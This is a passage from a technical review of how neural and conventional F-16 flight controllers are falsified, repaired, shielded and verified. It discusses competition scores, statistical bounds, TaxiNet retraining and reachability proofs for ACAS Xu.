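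Two results fit the pattern less well. ATheNA's guide directs the search to the corner and makes up half of the score it minimises, yet the tool needs about 150 flights. The search method may be responsible, since simulated annealing moves towards the corner gradually and then has to hit a very small region. The other result is from gpt-oss-20b, an open model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tried. Even with the full prompt, it failed in one of ten runs and averaged 12.4 flights in the others, whereas trying each corner in turn would have taken at most seven.

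Getting a perfect score, as the larger model did, takes slightly more than blind guessing, which would find a crash on the first flight only a quarter of the time. Knowing that a steep, banked dive is dangerous would be enough. The model may also have seen the benchmark in training, since it has been public since 2018. These two explanations are hard to tell apart because OpenAI doesn't release the model's full reasoning.

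One simulation from each of the eight corners would test this argument in a few seconds. If it holds, the F-16 test mainly favors tools that try extreme values early, and a good score is weak evidence that a tool would find an unsafe region in the middle of a box. Engineers with a new controller should simulate the corners first in any case, because eight runs take almost no time.

### Why Part-X reported zero

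Part-X, which sorts the box into safe, unsafe and undecided parts, found no F-16 crash in ten runs of up to 2,000 flights each. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the unsafe share of the box is zero to zero. ConBO-LS, from the same team and toolbox, found a crash in every run. Unless the two used different starting altitudes, the interval must be wrong, because if a flight ends clearly below ground, nearby points in the box also lead to crashes and the unsafe share can't be exactly zero.

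The settings that Khandait and colleagues list suggest how this could happen. Part-X starts with 20 flights and adds 20 guided ones in each undecided part. If the true margin falls below zero only in a sliver at one corner, the surrogate may still predict a margin safely above zero everywhere. Part-X then classifies the box as safe and stops searching for its lowest point. It still runs 50 flights per round in the parts it has classified, but these can also miss the sliver. ConBO-LS has no classification step and keeps searching until it finds a crash or runs out of flights.

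Part-X then estimates the unsafe share by evaluating the surrogate at 20 batches of 500 points. An unsafe sliver with 0.01 percent of the box would contain about one of those 10,000 points, and that point would count only if the surrogate predicted a crash there. If the surrogate predicts no crash at any of the points, every batch gives an estimate of zero, and an interval based on the differences between batches has no width. Such an interval doesn't account for an error shared by all the batches.

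Results from other benchmarks confirm that Part-X can report an unsafe share of zero when the true share is larger. On one requirement about a car's gears, it found a counterexample in all ten runs, after 66.5 simulations on average, and still gave an interval from zero to zero. Random search needed 74.1 simulations on average for the same requirement, which implies an unsafe share of around 1.3 percent. On a requirement about the distances between five cars, Part-X found violations in 19 of 20 runs and again reported zero. The cause may differ between benchmarks. In the gear benchmark, for instance, robustness changes in steps, which a Gaussian process models badly.

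The 3/n rule gives a weaker bound that doesn't depend on a surrogate. If the 20 initial flights in each run were uniformly random, Part-X's ten runs include 200 random flights without a crash, which limits the unsafe share to 1.5 percent. More random flights without a crash would lower this limit, but not to zero.

Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the Part-X results in depth, so readers who take the F-16 interval from their table get no warning that other tools found crashes in the same input region.

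### Scores that nobody has checked

The competition has had an independent checker since 2021. It tests whether the submitted inputs are within the permitted ranges, whether they violate the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the result. The checker still didn't support the F-16 model in 2026, so all the F-16 scores are the teams' own counts. Khandait and colleagues introduced the checks to catch honest errors and have seen no sign of cheating.

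The checks have found discrepancies on other benchmarks. In an engine test, the checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the file format had rounded throttle values slightly below 61.2 degrees up to exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid. Similar rounding on the F-16 could cause a crash that goes an inch below ground to be recorded as a recovery.

More seriously, the teams may not be running the same test. The published rules omit the starting altitude, and values used elsewhere range from 2,330 to 4,040 feet. The teams may also be using different versions of the aircraft model, since ATheNA and CRLFal are MATLAB tools and Ψ-TaLiRo is written in Python.

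FReaK's score is a reason to take this seriously. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that FReaK needs one random simulation before building its first surrogate. On several easy requirements it averages 2.0 or 2.1 simulations, which fits one random run followed by one successful proposal. An average of 1.0 on the F-16 would then mean that the first random flight crashed in all ten runs. That would be very unlikely unless at least 74 percent of the box were unsafe, nearly 5,000 times the upper limit from Khandait's random searches.

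FReaK may have started from a lower altitude or a non-random point, or it may have left the first flight out of its count. In the first two cases, it found the crash before it had a surrogate, so the score doesn't show how well Koopman models work on the F-16. The score also conflicts with FReaK's failure on the F-16 in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, so it is weak evidence that a linear model can handle the recovery's mode switches.

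FlexiFal's results are also hard to reconcile with a tiny unsafe region. A tree built from 400 flights divides the box into at most 400 leaves, so the average leaf holds at least 0.25 percent of the box. If half the flights from a leaf holding 0.25 percent crash, as may have happened in FlexiFal's search for 50 counterexamples, about 0.12 percent of the box is unsafe, which is eight times Khandait's limit. The difference may arise because the leaf was smaller than average or because FlexiFal's aircraft had less room to recover.

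The scores also leave out running time. Teams use their own computers and different versions of MATLAB, so Khandait and colleagues compare only the number of simulations. Menghi and colleagues published the share of running time that each tool spent on simulation. On the F-16 this was 99.4 percent for ATheNA and 2.6 percent for the entry that was probably OGAN. If those figures are right, OGAN took as long to run its 612 simulations as about 23,500 simulations would take by themselves. Khandait and colleagues dropped the measure in 2024 after finding that teams used different formulas for it, and it hadn't returned by 2026.

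The ranking could change if it accounted for running time. If gpt-5-mini is as slow on the F-16 as it was on the car benchmark, LLM-Falsifier's single test would take nearly as long as ATheNA's 147 flights on the slowest F-16 code.

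## When a neural network flies the F-16

The stock controller's crashes probably lie near a corner of the search box, because its recovery always follows the same sequence. A neural network has no fixed sequence, so its commands depend on its training data and can be poor wherever those data were sparse. A network could recover from the steepest dive in the box and still crash from a moderate one in the middle.

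Sparse regions in the training data are hard to avoid. Suppose an engineer divides each of five starting conditions into five ranges, which gives 3,125 combinations, and trains the network on 10,000 flights from uniformly random starts. Each combination gets about three flights on average, but by chance about 130 get none. Flights that start elsewhere may pass through similar states, which makes the real gaps smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

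Elimelech and colleagues point out that well-trained controllers are especially hard to falsify, presumably because their remaining failures are rare. They also mention recent methods that choose the next test by monitoring the network's calculations during a run, which a black-box tool can't do.

Retraining the network also changes which flight conditions are unsafe. Each weight affects the commands in many attitudes, so retraining can remove one crash and create another. Old counterexamples and surrogates therefore go out of date. For example, a Gaussian process fitted to 500 flights of the old network predicts the safety margins of that network, not the retrained one.

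### Gradients through the closed loop

One advantage of networks for a search is that software can usually calculate their gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each input. For a flight that clears the ground by 120 feet, the gradient might show that one more degree of dive would reduce that clearance by 30 feet and one more degree of bank would reduce it by 8. The search can then move straight towards a more dangerous start.

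Yaghoubi and Fainekos brought this idea to closed loops with neural controllers in 2018. Their method starts from an ordinary simulation, finds the critical time t* and the nearest point z* that would violate the requirement, and then works backwards:

1. Approximate the closed loop along the flight by linear equations, dx/dt ≈ A(t)x + B(t)w, where x is the state and w is the input from outside, such as a gust.
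2. Set λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*, the gap between the flight and the violation.
3. Solve dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ backwards from the critical time to the start. At each moment, λ then shows how a small change in the state would affect the final gap.
4. Change the starting state by −hλ(0) and the input at each moment by −hB(t)ᵀλ(t), where h is a step size. Move any value outside the search box back to its edge.
5. Simulate again. If the robustness fell, increase h. Otherwise, reduce it and retry.

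One backward calculation gives the direction in which to change each starting variable and the input at each moment. A black-box search would need at least one extra simulation per variable to estimate these directions, so gradients help most when there are many variables.

The main test was a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The network was trained to copy a conventional controller. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. Starting from three different constant flows, the gradient search cut the robustness from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never found a violation. It needed a second method to supply better starting points.

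| Search method | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random with gradients | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 of 50 | 62 |

The random version switched to gradients only after 50 samples in a row without improving on the best result. More than half of its 87 simulations were therefore random samples, and switching earlier might have been faster. The violations were very small, with an average robustness of about −0.002 for a pressure band 0.5 wide.

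This is strong evidence that gradients help on one system with an input that varies over time. The only inputs in the competition's F-16 test are three starting angles, so a gradient would save fewer simulations there. It would help more if the aircraft flew through gusts, which vary over time.

### Dawson and Fan's neural F-16 controller

Dawson and Fan used gradients to find failures in an F-16 with a neural controller, and used those failures to improve the controller. They kept the stock controller and added a network that is active only below a certain altitude. The method adjusts about 1,800 parameters, including the network's weights and the altitude threshold.

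Five starting conditions vary at random, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The table is based on the assumption that the second number in each published distribution is a standard deviation.

| Starting condition | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1,500 ft | 200 ft |
| Roll | 0° | 22.5° |
| Pitch | −36° | 22.5° |
| Roll rate | 0° per second | 22.5° per second |
| Pitch rate | 0° per second | 22.5° per second |

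These flights start lower than the competition's, but usually in a shallower dive. At the benchmark's usual 540 feet per second, a 5-g pull-up from the average dive loses about 420 feet. However, about one start in twenty is too low and steep for a 5-g pull-up, even if the aircraft didn't have to roll level first. If the assumed speed is right, no repair that stays within 5 g could bring the failure rate much below 5 percent.

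Each simulation lasts 15 seconds. It stops early if the aircraft crashes, if the angle of attack leaves the range from −10 to 45 degrees, or if sideslip exceeds 30 degrees. The aerodynamic model isn't accurate beyond those angles.

A cost J replaces robustness, with higher values for worse flights:

J = [200 − lowest altitude]₊ / 10 + the average over the flight of (roll² + pitch² + α² + β²)/π².

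Here α is the angle of attack and β is the sideslip. The bracket with the plus sign grows as the aircraft descends below 200 feet and is almost constant above that altitude. The second term is usually small and favours level, steady flight. The cost is therefore about 10 for a flight that clears the ground by 100 feet and about 20 for one that hits the ground.

Two details could distort the results. Dawson and Fan treat a cost of 15 or more as a crash, but a flight that clears the ground by 50 feet also has a cost of 15 under this formula. The formula also has no penalty for leaving the model's valid range. If the aircraft goes out of control at 1,000 feet and the simulation stops there, the lowest altitude is 1,000 feet and the cost is low. Unless the code handles this case separately, the method could count a loss of control as a safe flight.

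### Sampling failures and repairing the controller

An ordinary falsification search looks for the worst flight. Dawson and Fan instead draw a varied set of failures, in which each starting condition y appears with a probability proportional to

p(y) e^J,

where p(y) is how likely the start is in service. Suppose one start leads to a crash, and another is ten times as likely but clears the ground by 100 feet. The costs differ by 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the method favours the crash by about 2,200 to 1. Because the simulation stops at the ground, all crashes cost about the same, and among crashes the method favours the likelier ones.

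Repair applies the same idea in reverse to the network's weights. The probability of each set of weights is proportional to exp(−c), where c is its average cost on the current failures, so networks that recover from those failures are more likely.

The method samples from these distributions by taking repeated small steps. Each step follows the gradient and adds random noise, and the method then accepts or rejects it so that the samples end up with the right probabilities. The noise lets the search leave a local minimum where plain gradient descent would stop. To get the gradients, Dawson and Fan used a version of the F-16 simulation in JAX, a Python library that can differentiate whole programs.

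The method alternates between the two tasks:

1. Draw ten networks and ten starting conditions at random.
2. Take five steps with each network towards weights that do well on the current ten starts.
3. Select the network that performs best on those starts.
4. Take five steps with each start towards likely and serious failures of that network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 rounds.

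This comes to roughly 55,000 simulated flights, far more than the competition's limit of 1,500. But the result is an improved controller as well as a set of failures.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) explain in *RADIUM*, an extended version of the work, that alternating between searching for failures and repairing the controller matters because, after a repair, the old failures no longer show where the controller is weak. If an engineer finds 50 crashes, retrains the network until it recovers from all 50, and stops there, the network may look safe but still crash from other starting conditions.

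### What the repair achieved

Dawson and Fan compared their own method, with and without gradients, against two others. Domain randomisation trains the network to do well on average over random starts. The other alternates between finding failures and repairing them, as theirs does, but uses plain gradient descent for both. They then tested each controller on 100,000 random starts and checked whether the predicted failures were representative of its worst flights.

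The paper reports its F-16 results only as plots of cost, with no failure rate before or after repair. Its discussion is mostly about other systems. On drone formations and power grids, the first two methods wrongly indicated that they had repaired every predicted failure, although the random tests still included many high-cost runs. The paper also lists drones, search robots and power grids, but not the F-16, as the cases where gradients clearly sped up the method.

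The F-16 experiment shows that the method can run on a neural flight controller, but it is weak evidence of how much safer the controller became. The best numerical evidence comes from a hardware test in *RADIUM*, which does not include an F-16. Dawson and colleagues repaired a camera-guided controller for a one-tenth-scale car and tested it in 20 random conditions. The repaired controller was five times safer than the original, although 20 tests are too few to measure a low failure rate.

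Domain randomisation sometimes performed better on average than the new repair method, probably because it trained on ordinary conditions instead of a set of difficult ones. A repaired F-16 controller could therefore recover from more extreme dives but handle common ones less well. Dawson and Fan suggest training on both kinds of data.

### A learned throttle with a safety shield

Beirami and Islam studied a different way to deal with failures. They left the network unchanged and added a program called a shield, which can change the network's commands during flight.

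They trained this throttle network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update changes the network. The reward penalises airspeed errors and sudden throttle changes, and gives a bonus when the airspeed is within 5 percent of its target. The STL requirement isn't part of the reward. In the easiest test it is

always[50, 60] (|V − V₀|/V₀ ≤ 0.05),

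where V is the airspeed and V₀ is the target, so the aircraft has 50 seconds to settle.

The study compared two shields. The first only limits how fast the throttle can change. The second uses conformal prediction to estimate whether a command will lead to a violation:

1. For each throttle setting within reach, predict the next airspeed with a linear formula.
2. Add an error margin on both sides, large enough to cover 70 percent of the errors on held-out data.
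3. Repeat the prediction for six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and compute the worst robustness within the margins.
4. Apply the setting that restricts the network least while keeping this robustness positive. If there isn't one, apply the setting with the highest robustness.

Beirami and Islam then made the conditions harder without retraining the network. The mild test added slight sensor noise and a limit on throttle speed. The moderate test capped the throttle and increased the noise or delay. The strong test combined stronger versions of these with a new target speed in mid-flight and a switch to the benchmark's polynomial (Morelli) aerodynamics model. The requirement also became stricter with each test. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 20.

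| Test | Requirement | Network alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Within 5% for the last 10 seconds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild | Within 4% for the last 8 seconds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | Within 3% for the last 6 seconds | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong | Within 2% for the last 5 seconds | 12 | 15 | 19 |

In the strong test, the conformal shield's lead over the unshielded network is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the simple rate limit is less certain, because a gap of at least four flights would occur about 18 percent of the time if the two shields were equally good.

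The paper's average robustness of 0.017 for the rate-limit shield in the strong test also looks wrong. Robustness in that test can't exceed 0.02, the width of the permitted error, and it is never positive for a violation, so fifteen successes and five violations can average at most 0.015.

The 19 successes are better evidence than the probabilistic guarantee, which Beirami and Islam describe as strong. The guarantee is limited because its margin covers only 70 percent of one-step errors, while the shield chains six predictions together. They also measured those errors in undisturbed flights. The aircraft behaves differently in the strong test, so the coverage no longer follows from the theory unless the margin is widened enough to allow for the change.

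The shield also slows the aircraft's response. When the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the network alone, 4.7 with the rate limit and 6.3 with the conformal shield. This delay matters little when the aircraft is holding a steady speed, but it could be fatal in a low dive.

This stress test did not search for the worst disturbance. Such a search would hardly have needed a surrogate, because the unshielded network failed 8 of 20 flights in the strong test, and at that rate random testing takes an average of 2.5 flights to find a violation.

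### Other learned controllers for the F-16

In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a neural network operates all four of the aircraft's controls. It has to bring the F-16 to an altitude between 50 and 150 feet while staying below 1,000 feet and within 200 feet of the centreline of a flight corridor. The test measured how often the aircraft stayed inside the corridor and how often it settled at the target altitude. A standard method, CPPO, was usually safe but rarely reached the target. The new method was about as safe and reached the target 70 times as often. Counting only crashes would have missed this difference, because a controller can avoid the ground by never flying low.

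*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) trains a safety filter for the F-16. A neural network learns a control barrier function, which assigns a number to every state, and the filter changes another controller's commands only when they would take this number past a safety limit. The filter can adjust three of the aircraft's controls, while a simple proportional controller handles the throttle. In the test, the filter kept the altitude within limits from a significantly larger set of starting states than the alternatives did.

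*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes numerous flight tests of this kind of filter on the VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter used control barrier functions to enforce limits on g-force, altitude and location. It is an add-on that could also protect an aircraft from a learned controller's mistakes. If it were used that way, a falsification search should test the network and filter together, because the filter may prevent some crashes and cause others.

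The collision-avoidance controller in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* flies a simulated Hurjet, so its results don't apply to the F-16 benchmark.

### TaxiNet: from failures to causes

The F-16 work doesn't report failure rates, but a study of another aircraft task does. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. The Berkeley researchers who ran the tests didn't know at first which images Boeing had used to train the network.

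The tests varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in a flight simulator. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55 percent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9 percent.

Plots of robustness against each condition showed several weak spots. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning and about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image shortly after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared.

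To find out which component was at fault, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the counterexamples. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused all those failures. An engineer could run a similar test on the F-16 by replaying a network's crashes with another controller. If that controller recovered the aircraft, the crash would have been avoidable.

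Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from two weak parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering a wider range of conditions, which didn't require any counterexamples. The extra images helped at the runway crossing, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, and performance got worse along the rest of the runway.

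Adding failures to an existing training set was even less reliable. The researchers took the network with 82 percent success and trained it further with 20 percent more images. Adding random images raised its success rate to 85 percent. Adding images from conditions where a search had found failures left it at 82 percent, and adding images of the runway crossing lowered it to 73 percent. An engineer who retested only the old failures could miss this decline, so a retrained controller needs a new search of the whole box of flight conditions.

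### What remains untested

None of these F-16 studies compares surrogate methods on a learned controller.

| Study | What the learned part does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Fan | Assists the stock controller at low altitude | Search with and without gradients, then 100,000 random starts |
| *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control* | Flies the whole aircraft | Rates of staying safe and reaching the target |
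| *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* | Corrects another controller's commands | Size of the safe region |
| Beirami and Islam | Sets the throttle | 20 flights in each of four conditions |

The surrogate tools have the opposite gap, since the competition and *BEACON* tested them on the F-16 only with its stock controller.

The competition's rankings may not carry over to a network that fails in a small pocket in the middle of the box instead of in a corner. If the pocket fills one ten-thousandth of the box, a decision tree that starts with 400 random flights would have only a 4 percent chance of including one from the pocket. A Gaussian process with a long kernel length could predict safe margins throughout it. Random search would need 10,000 flights on average to find a failure, but these would take only about 15 minutes to 2 hours on the F-16 model. Surrogates might therefore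 do worse than random search on this problem, so a fair comparison would have to include random search.

The comparison would also need one fixed network that every team can download, and a stated starting altitude and aerodynamic model. If each team trained its own network, a high score could come from either a good search tool or a bad controller.

After retraining, a tool might be able to reuse old flights. It could treat the old network's margins as rough predictions of the new network's, as in multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation. This could save many flights if retraining changes the margins only slightly, but it could mislead the search where retraining has created new failures.

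## What the search contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some engineers call it an assurance case. It starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with a test, an analysis or a record. For a neural network that has to pull an F-16 out of dives, the smaller claims might be:

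1. The written requirement covers the dangers that matter.
2. The controller meets the requirement in simulation, in all the conditions expected in service.
3. The simulation behaves enough like the aircraft.
4. If the controller fails anyway, something else prevents the crash.

A falsification tool only tests whether the controller meets the requirement in simulation. Even there, Cao, Thibeault and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards assurance case evidence generation through search based testing*, a search that finds nothing doesn't guarantee correctness, which limits its value as evidence. They worked towards guarantees that hold after a finite number of tests with a stated confidence, and demonstrated the approach on the F-16 ground-collision benchmark. Part-X has the same aim, but it gave an unsafe share of exactly zero on a competition test where other tools found crashes. A safety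 case therefore can't rely on such a number unless the assumptions behind it have been checked.

### Counterexamples and unsuccessful searches

One counterexample disproves the claim that the simulated aircraft recovers from every start in the search box. The engineer can then change the controller, which means searching the whole box again. They can instead narrow the claim, for example to dives that start above 2,400 feet, but then they have to explain in the safety case what keeps the aircraft out of dives that start lower. They can also argue that the failure is rare enough to accept, which requires an estimate of how often such dives occur in service, as in Bayesian safety validation.

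Before any of this, the engineer should check that the crash isn't a numerical error. A simulator advances in small time steps and makes a slight error at each one, so a flight that ends half an inch below the ground in simulation may actually stay above it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers the competition's category for neural-network controllers, describes how the tool CORA handles this. When an ordinary simulation violates the requirement, CORA repeats the flight with a method that computes a set of states guaranteed to contain the true one at every moment. If the whole set is below ground at some moment, the crash is certain in the model.

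A search that finds no unsafe flight is harder to use. If the flights were random, the 3/n rule gives a bound on the unsafe share of the box. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) shows what such a search can miss. Sheikhi and Bak simulated neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft to turn away from another aircraft. In one set-up, the two aircraft start at different altitudes and take more than 25 seconds to reach the same one. A million flights with random distances, speeds and headings produced no collision.

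When Sheikhi and Bak fixed both speeds and varied only the distance and heading, however, a million flights produced three collisions. Another million, with only the distance and the other aircraft's speed varying, produced five. Those starts all lie within the ranges of the first search, so unless the timing differed, the first search missed failures that were there. Its 3/n bound of three in a million could still be correct, but a claim that no collision was possible would have been false. (The published table labels the rates both as percentages and as collisions per million. Only percentages make sense, since a million flights can't produce 0.0003 of a collision.)

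A guided search has no such bound, but an engineer can test the search tool by deliberately weakening the controller until it has a small, known unsafe region and checking whether the tool finds it. If the tool succeeds in ten runs out of ten, finding no crash with the real controller is stronger evidence that it is safe, although the real controller may fail in different ways.

### Where the simulator and the aircraft part

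Flight tests of *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the safety filter for the X-62A (the modified F-16 also known as VISTA), give a small example of model error. In the filter's model, the g-force follows the commanded value with a lag and never overshoots it, so keeping the command between 0.2 and 4 g provably keeps the g-force within those limits. In flight, a pilot pulled hard on the stick and the filter held the command at the limit, but the measured g-force still exceeded it by a fraction of a g. The proof was correct for the model but did not hold exactly for the aircraft. Exceeding the limit by that much does little harm, but an error of this kind could make a recovery that clears the ground by a few feet in simulation hit the ground in flight.

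A search box can also leave out the conditions that cause failures. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues used a tool called SYSAI to test a neural taxiing system much like TaxiNet. SYSAI uses a surrogate to concentrate its tests near the edge of the safe region. When the box included only the aircraft's starting position and heading, SYSAI mapped a region of safe starts. The researchers then added camera faults. When the image had the wrong brightness or contrast, the aircraft veered off the runway in many runs. A black square 10 pixels wide, representing dirt or an insect on the lens, had little effect in most parts of the image but a large effect near the horizon and the front wheel.

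The search in the competition's F-16 benchmark varies only three angles, so it can't find a crash caused by a faulty airspeed sensor, a jammed elevator or a heavy load under one wing.

The requirement may also omit a hazard. "Altitude above zero" does not limit g-force. This omission matters little for the stock controller, whose recovery commands 5 g, but a neural network trained only to miss the ground might learn to pull much harder. By the earlier pull-up formula, a 10-g recovery from the competition's dive loses about 670 feet, compared with 1,440 feet at 5 g. The 10-g controller would therefore score about 770 feet higher on robustness while exceeding the 9-g limit that protects the pilot and the airframe.

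Other failures exist only in the simulation, such as F-16 crashes at angles of attack beyond the wind-tunnel data. In one of the failed runs that He and colleagues plotted, the aircraft ran out of fuel at the start of the runway, which had nothing to do with the network. An engineer who retrained a controller on such cases could make it worse at flying the real aircraft.

### Testing the simulator's assumptions

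One way to account for errors in the aircraft model is to search over its uncertain parameters as well as the starting attitude. The tool then looks for the worst combination of the two, so a recovery that survives the search doesn't depend on one exact set of parameter values. Some of the cases Heidlauf and colleagues proposed vary seven parameters. Adding the three starting angles makes ten inputs, which is about the practical limit for one standard form of Bayesian optimisation. This approach covers errors in the model's existing parameters, but not effects the model leaves out, such as the delay before a control surface moves.

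A second simulator helps if its errors differ from the first one's. The benchmark's two aerodynamic versions aren't very independent, because the polynomials in one come from the tables in the other. If the aircraft crashes from the same initial state in both versions, interpolation probably isn't the cause, but errors in the wind-tunnel data they share could be.

A model built from flight data is a better check. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one for the X-62A. It combines linear models fitted to flight-test measurements and includes time delays. In the paper, a neural network flew this simulated aircraft towards another one, and a safety filter designed on a simpler model had to take evasive action. The flight-data model is proprietary, so outside researchers can't use it to recheck published F-16 counterexamples.

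Flight tests check the aircraft itself, and they don't have to take place near the ground. In the Guardrails tests, engineers set an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. They told the pilot to try to fly through both, but the filter kept the aircraft between them. A test team could fly counterexamples and near misses from an F-16 search in the same way. However, the air at 18,700 feet is a little over half as dense as at sea level, so the aircraft would respond less strongly at the same airspeed.

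Flight tests are also few. The filter passed all 14 of its tests, over five flights in September 2024. Even if those tests had been random samples of service conditions, 14 successes would only put an upper bound of about 19 percent on the failure rate. The tests are mainly useful for checking whether the simulator predicted what happened.

### What reachability analysis has proved

Much of the work on proofs for aircraft has used ACAS Xu. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table, which took up 2 gigabytes even after they thinned it out. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about 5 megabytes. Once a second, one of the networks advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

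Many proofs about these networks are open-loop, meaning they concern a single calculation. A typical question might be whether a network ever advises a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Sheikhi and Bak point out that answering them doesn't prove that the aircraft avoids a collision. For instance, a network could alternate between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collide.

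Closed-loop proofs usually rely on reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this in steps:

1. Divide the possible situations into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere inside it.
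3. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin. Work out which cells the aircraft could enter next, assuming that the network could give any of a cell's advisories at any point in the cell.
4. Repeat until the set of cells settles down. If it contains no collision, none is possible in the model.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that reachability analysis proved closed-loop collision avoidance for two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The method overestimates what the aircraft can do, so it may raise a false alarm but won't miss a collision in the model. In the horizontal system, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second.

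If pilots sometimes respond late, a collision may be possible but extremely unlikely, and plain reachability analysis would still mark the system as unsafe. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper bound on the probability instead. For each cell c, the bound is

P(c) = max over possible advisories of Σ pᵢ × (the highest P among the cells that outcome i could lead to),

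where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. In an invented example, a network could advise either a left or a right turn from one cell. The pilot responds at once 70 percent of the time and late 30 percent of the time. After a left turn, the worst cells that these two outcomes lead to have collision probabilities of 2 and 10 percent, which gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 percent. A right turn gives 2.2 percent. The method uses 4.4 percent, because it assumes the worse advisory. To keep the bound from becoming uselessly high, Katz and colleagues split cells in which the network could give more than one advisory.

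Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for networks loosely inspired by ACAS X. These bounds depend on the assumed probabilities, so a safety case would also need evidence about how pilots actually respond.

Sheikhi and Bak's full problem is harder, because both speeds, the distance and the other aircraft's heading can take any value in wide ranges. In 2023 they thought it could not yet be verified. Complete safety also can't be proved for aircraft at the same altitude, because their random simulations produced eight collisions in a million flights. When the other aircraft turned steadily instead of flying straight, the number rose to between 411 and 599, depending on the turn. These simulations used a simple aircraft model that starts turning immediately. The benchmark also includes a version for the F-16 model, which has to roll before it can turn.

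Sasaki and colleagues report the latest results for other closed-loop systems with neural controllers. Four tools took part in 2026, and three attempted the benchmarks below.

| Benchmark | Starting conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, 12 variables | Three velocities and three angles, each from 0 to 1 | Three tools falsified it, in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | Positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero | Two tools verified it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
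| Vertical collision avoidance, pilot accelerates moderately | A 4-foot range of relative altitude, four descent rates | Three tools verified it for two descent rates and falsified it for two |
| Vertical collision avoidance, pilot makes the worst choice | The same | Two tools verified it for one descent rate and falsified it for three |

The airplane result is less alarming than it looks. The model has a mass of 1 and effectively no wings, since the network commands forces and moments directly. The requirement limits the sideways position and the three angles to between −1 and 1 for two seconds. The starting angles can be as high as 1, and from there any increase violates the requirement. The tool JuliaReach found its violation by starting every variable at its highest value, so trying a corner first also worked here.

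The quadrotor result is more encouraging, but it depends heavily on the tool. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starts within 0.004 of zero, a region a trillion times smaller by volume.

No one appears to have published a proof for the full 16-variable F-16 model in the eight years since Heidlauf and colleagues posed the problem. The main obstacle is probably the complexity of the aircraft model rather than the size of the network. Dawson and Fan's controller has only about 1,800 parameters, and the competition's tools handle networks with several hundred neurons. The aircraft model still has 13 variables after removing heading and horizontal position, which shouldn't affect a crash into flat ground, and dividing each variable into ten intervals makes ten trillion cells. The recovery logic also switches modes, and the look-up tables introduce abrupt changes in slope.

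*Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies another difficulty. The F-16 model's equations don't fit the form

rate of change = f(state) + g(state) × input,

because the commands pass through an autopilot and nonlinear aerodynamics. Control barrier functions, which many safety filters use, usually start from equations of this form. A verification team would need a different method or a simpler model, and a proof for a simpler model would leave its own gap to the aircraft.

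### Run-time assurance

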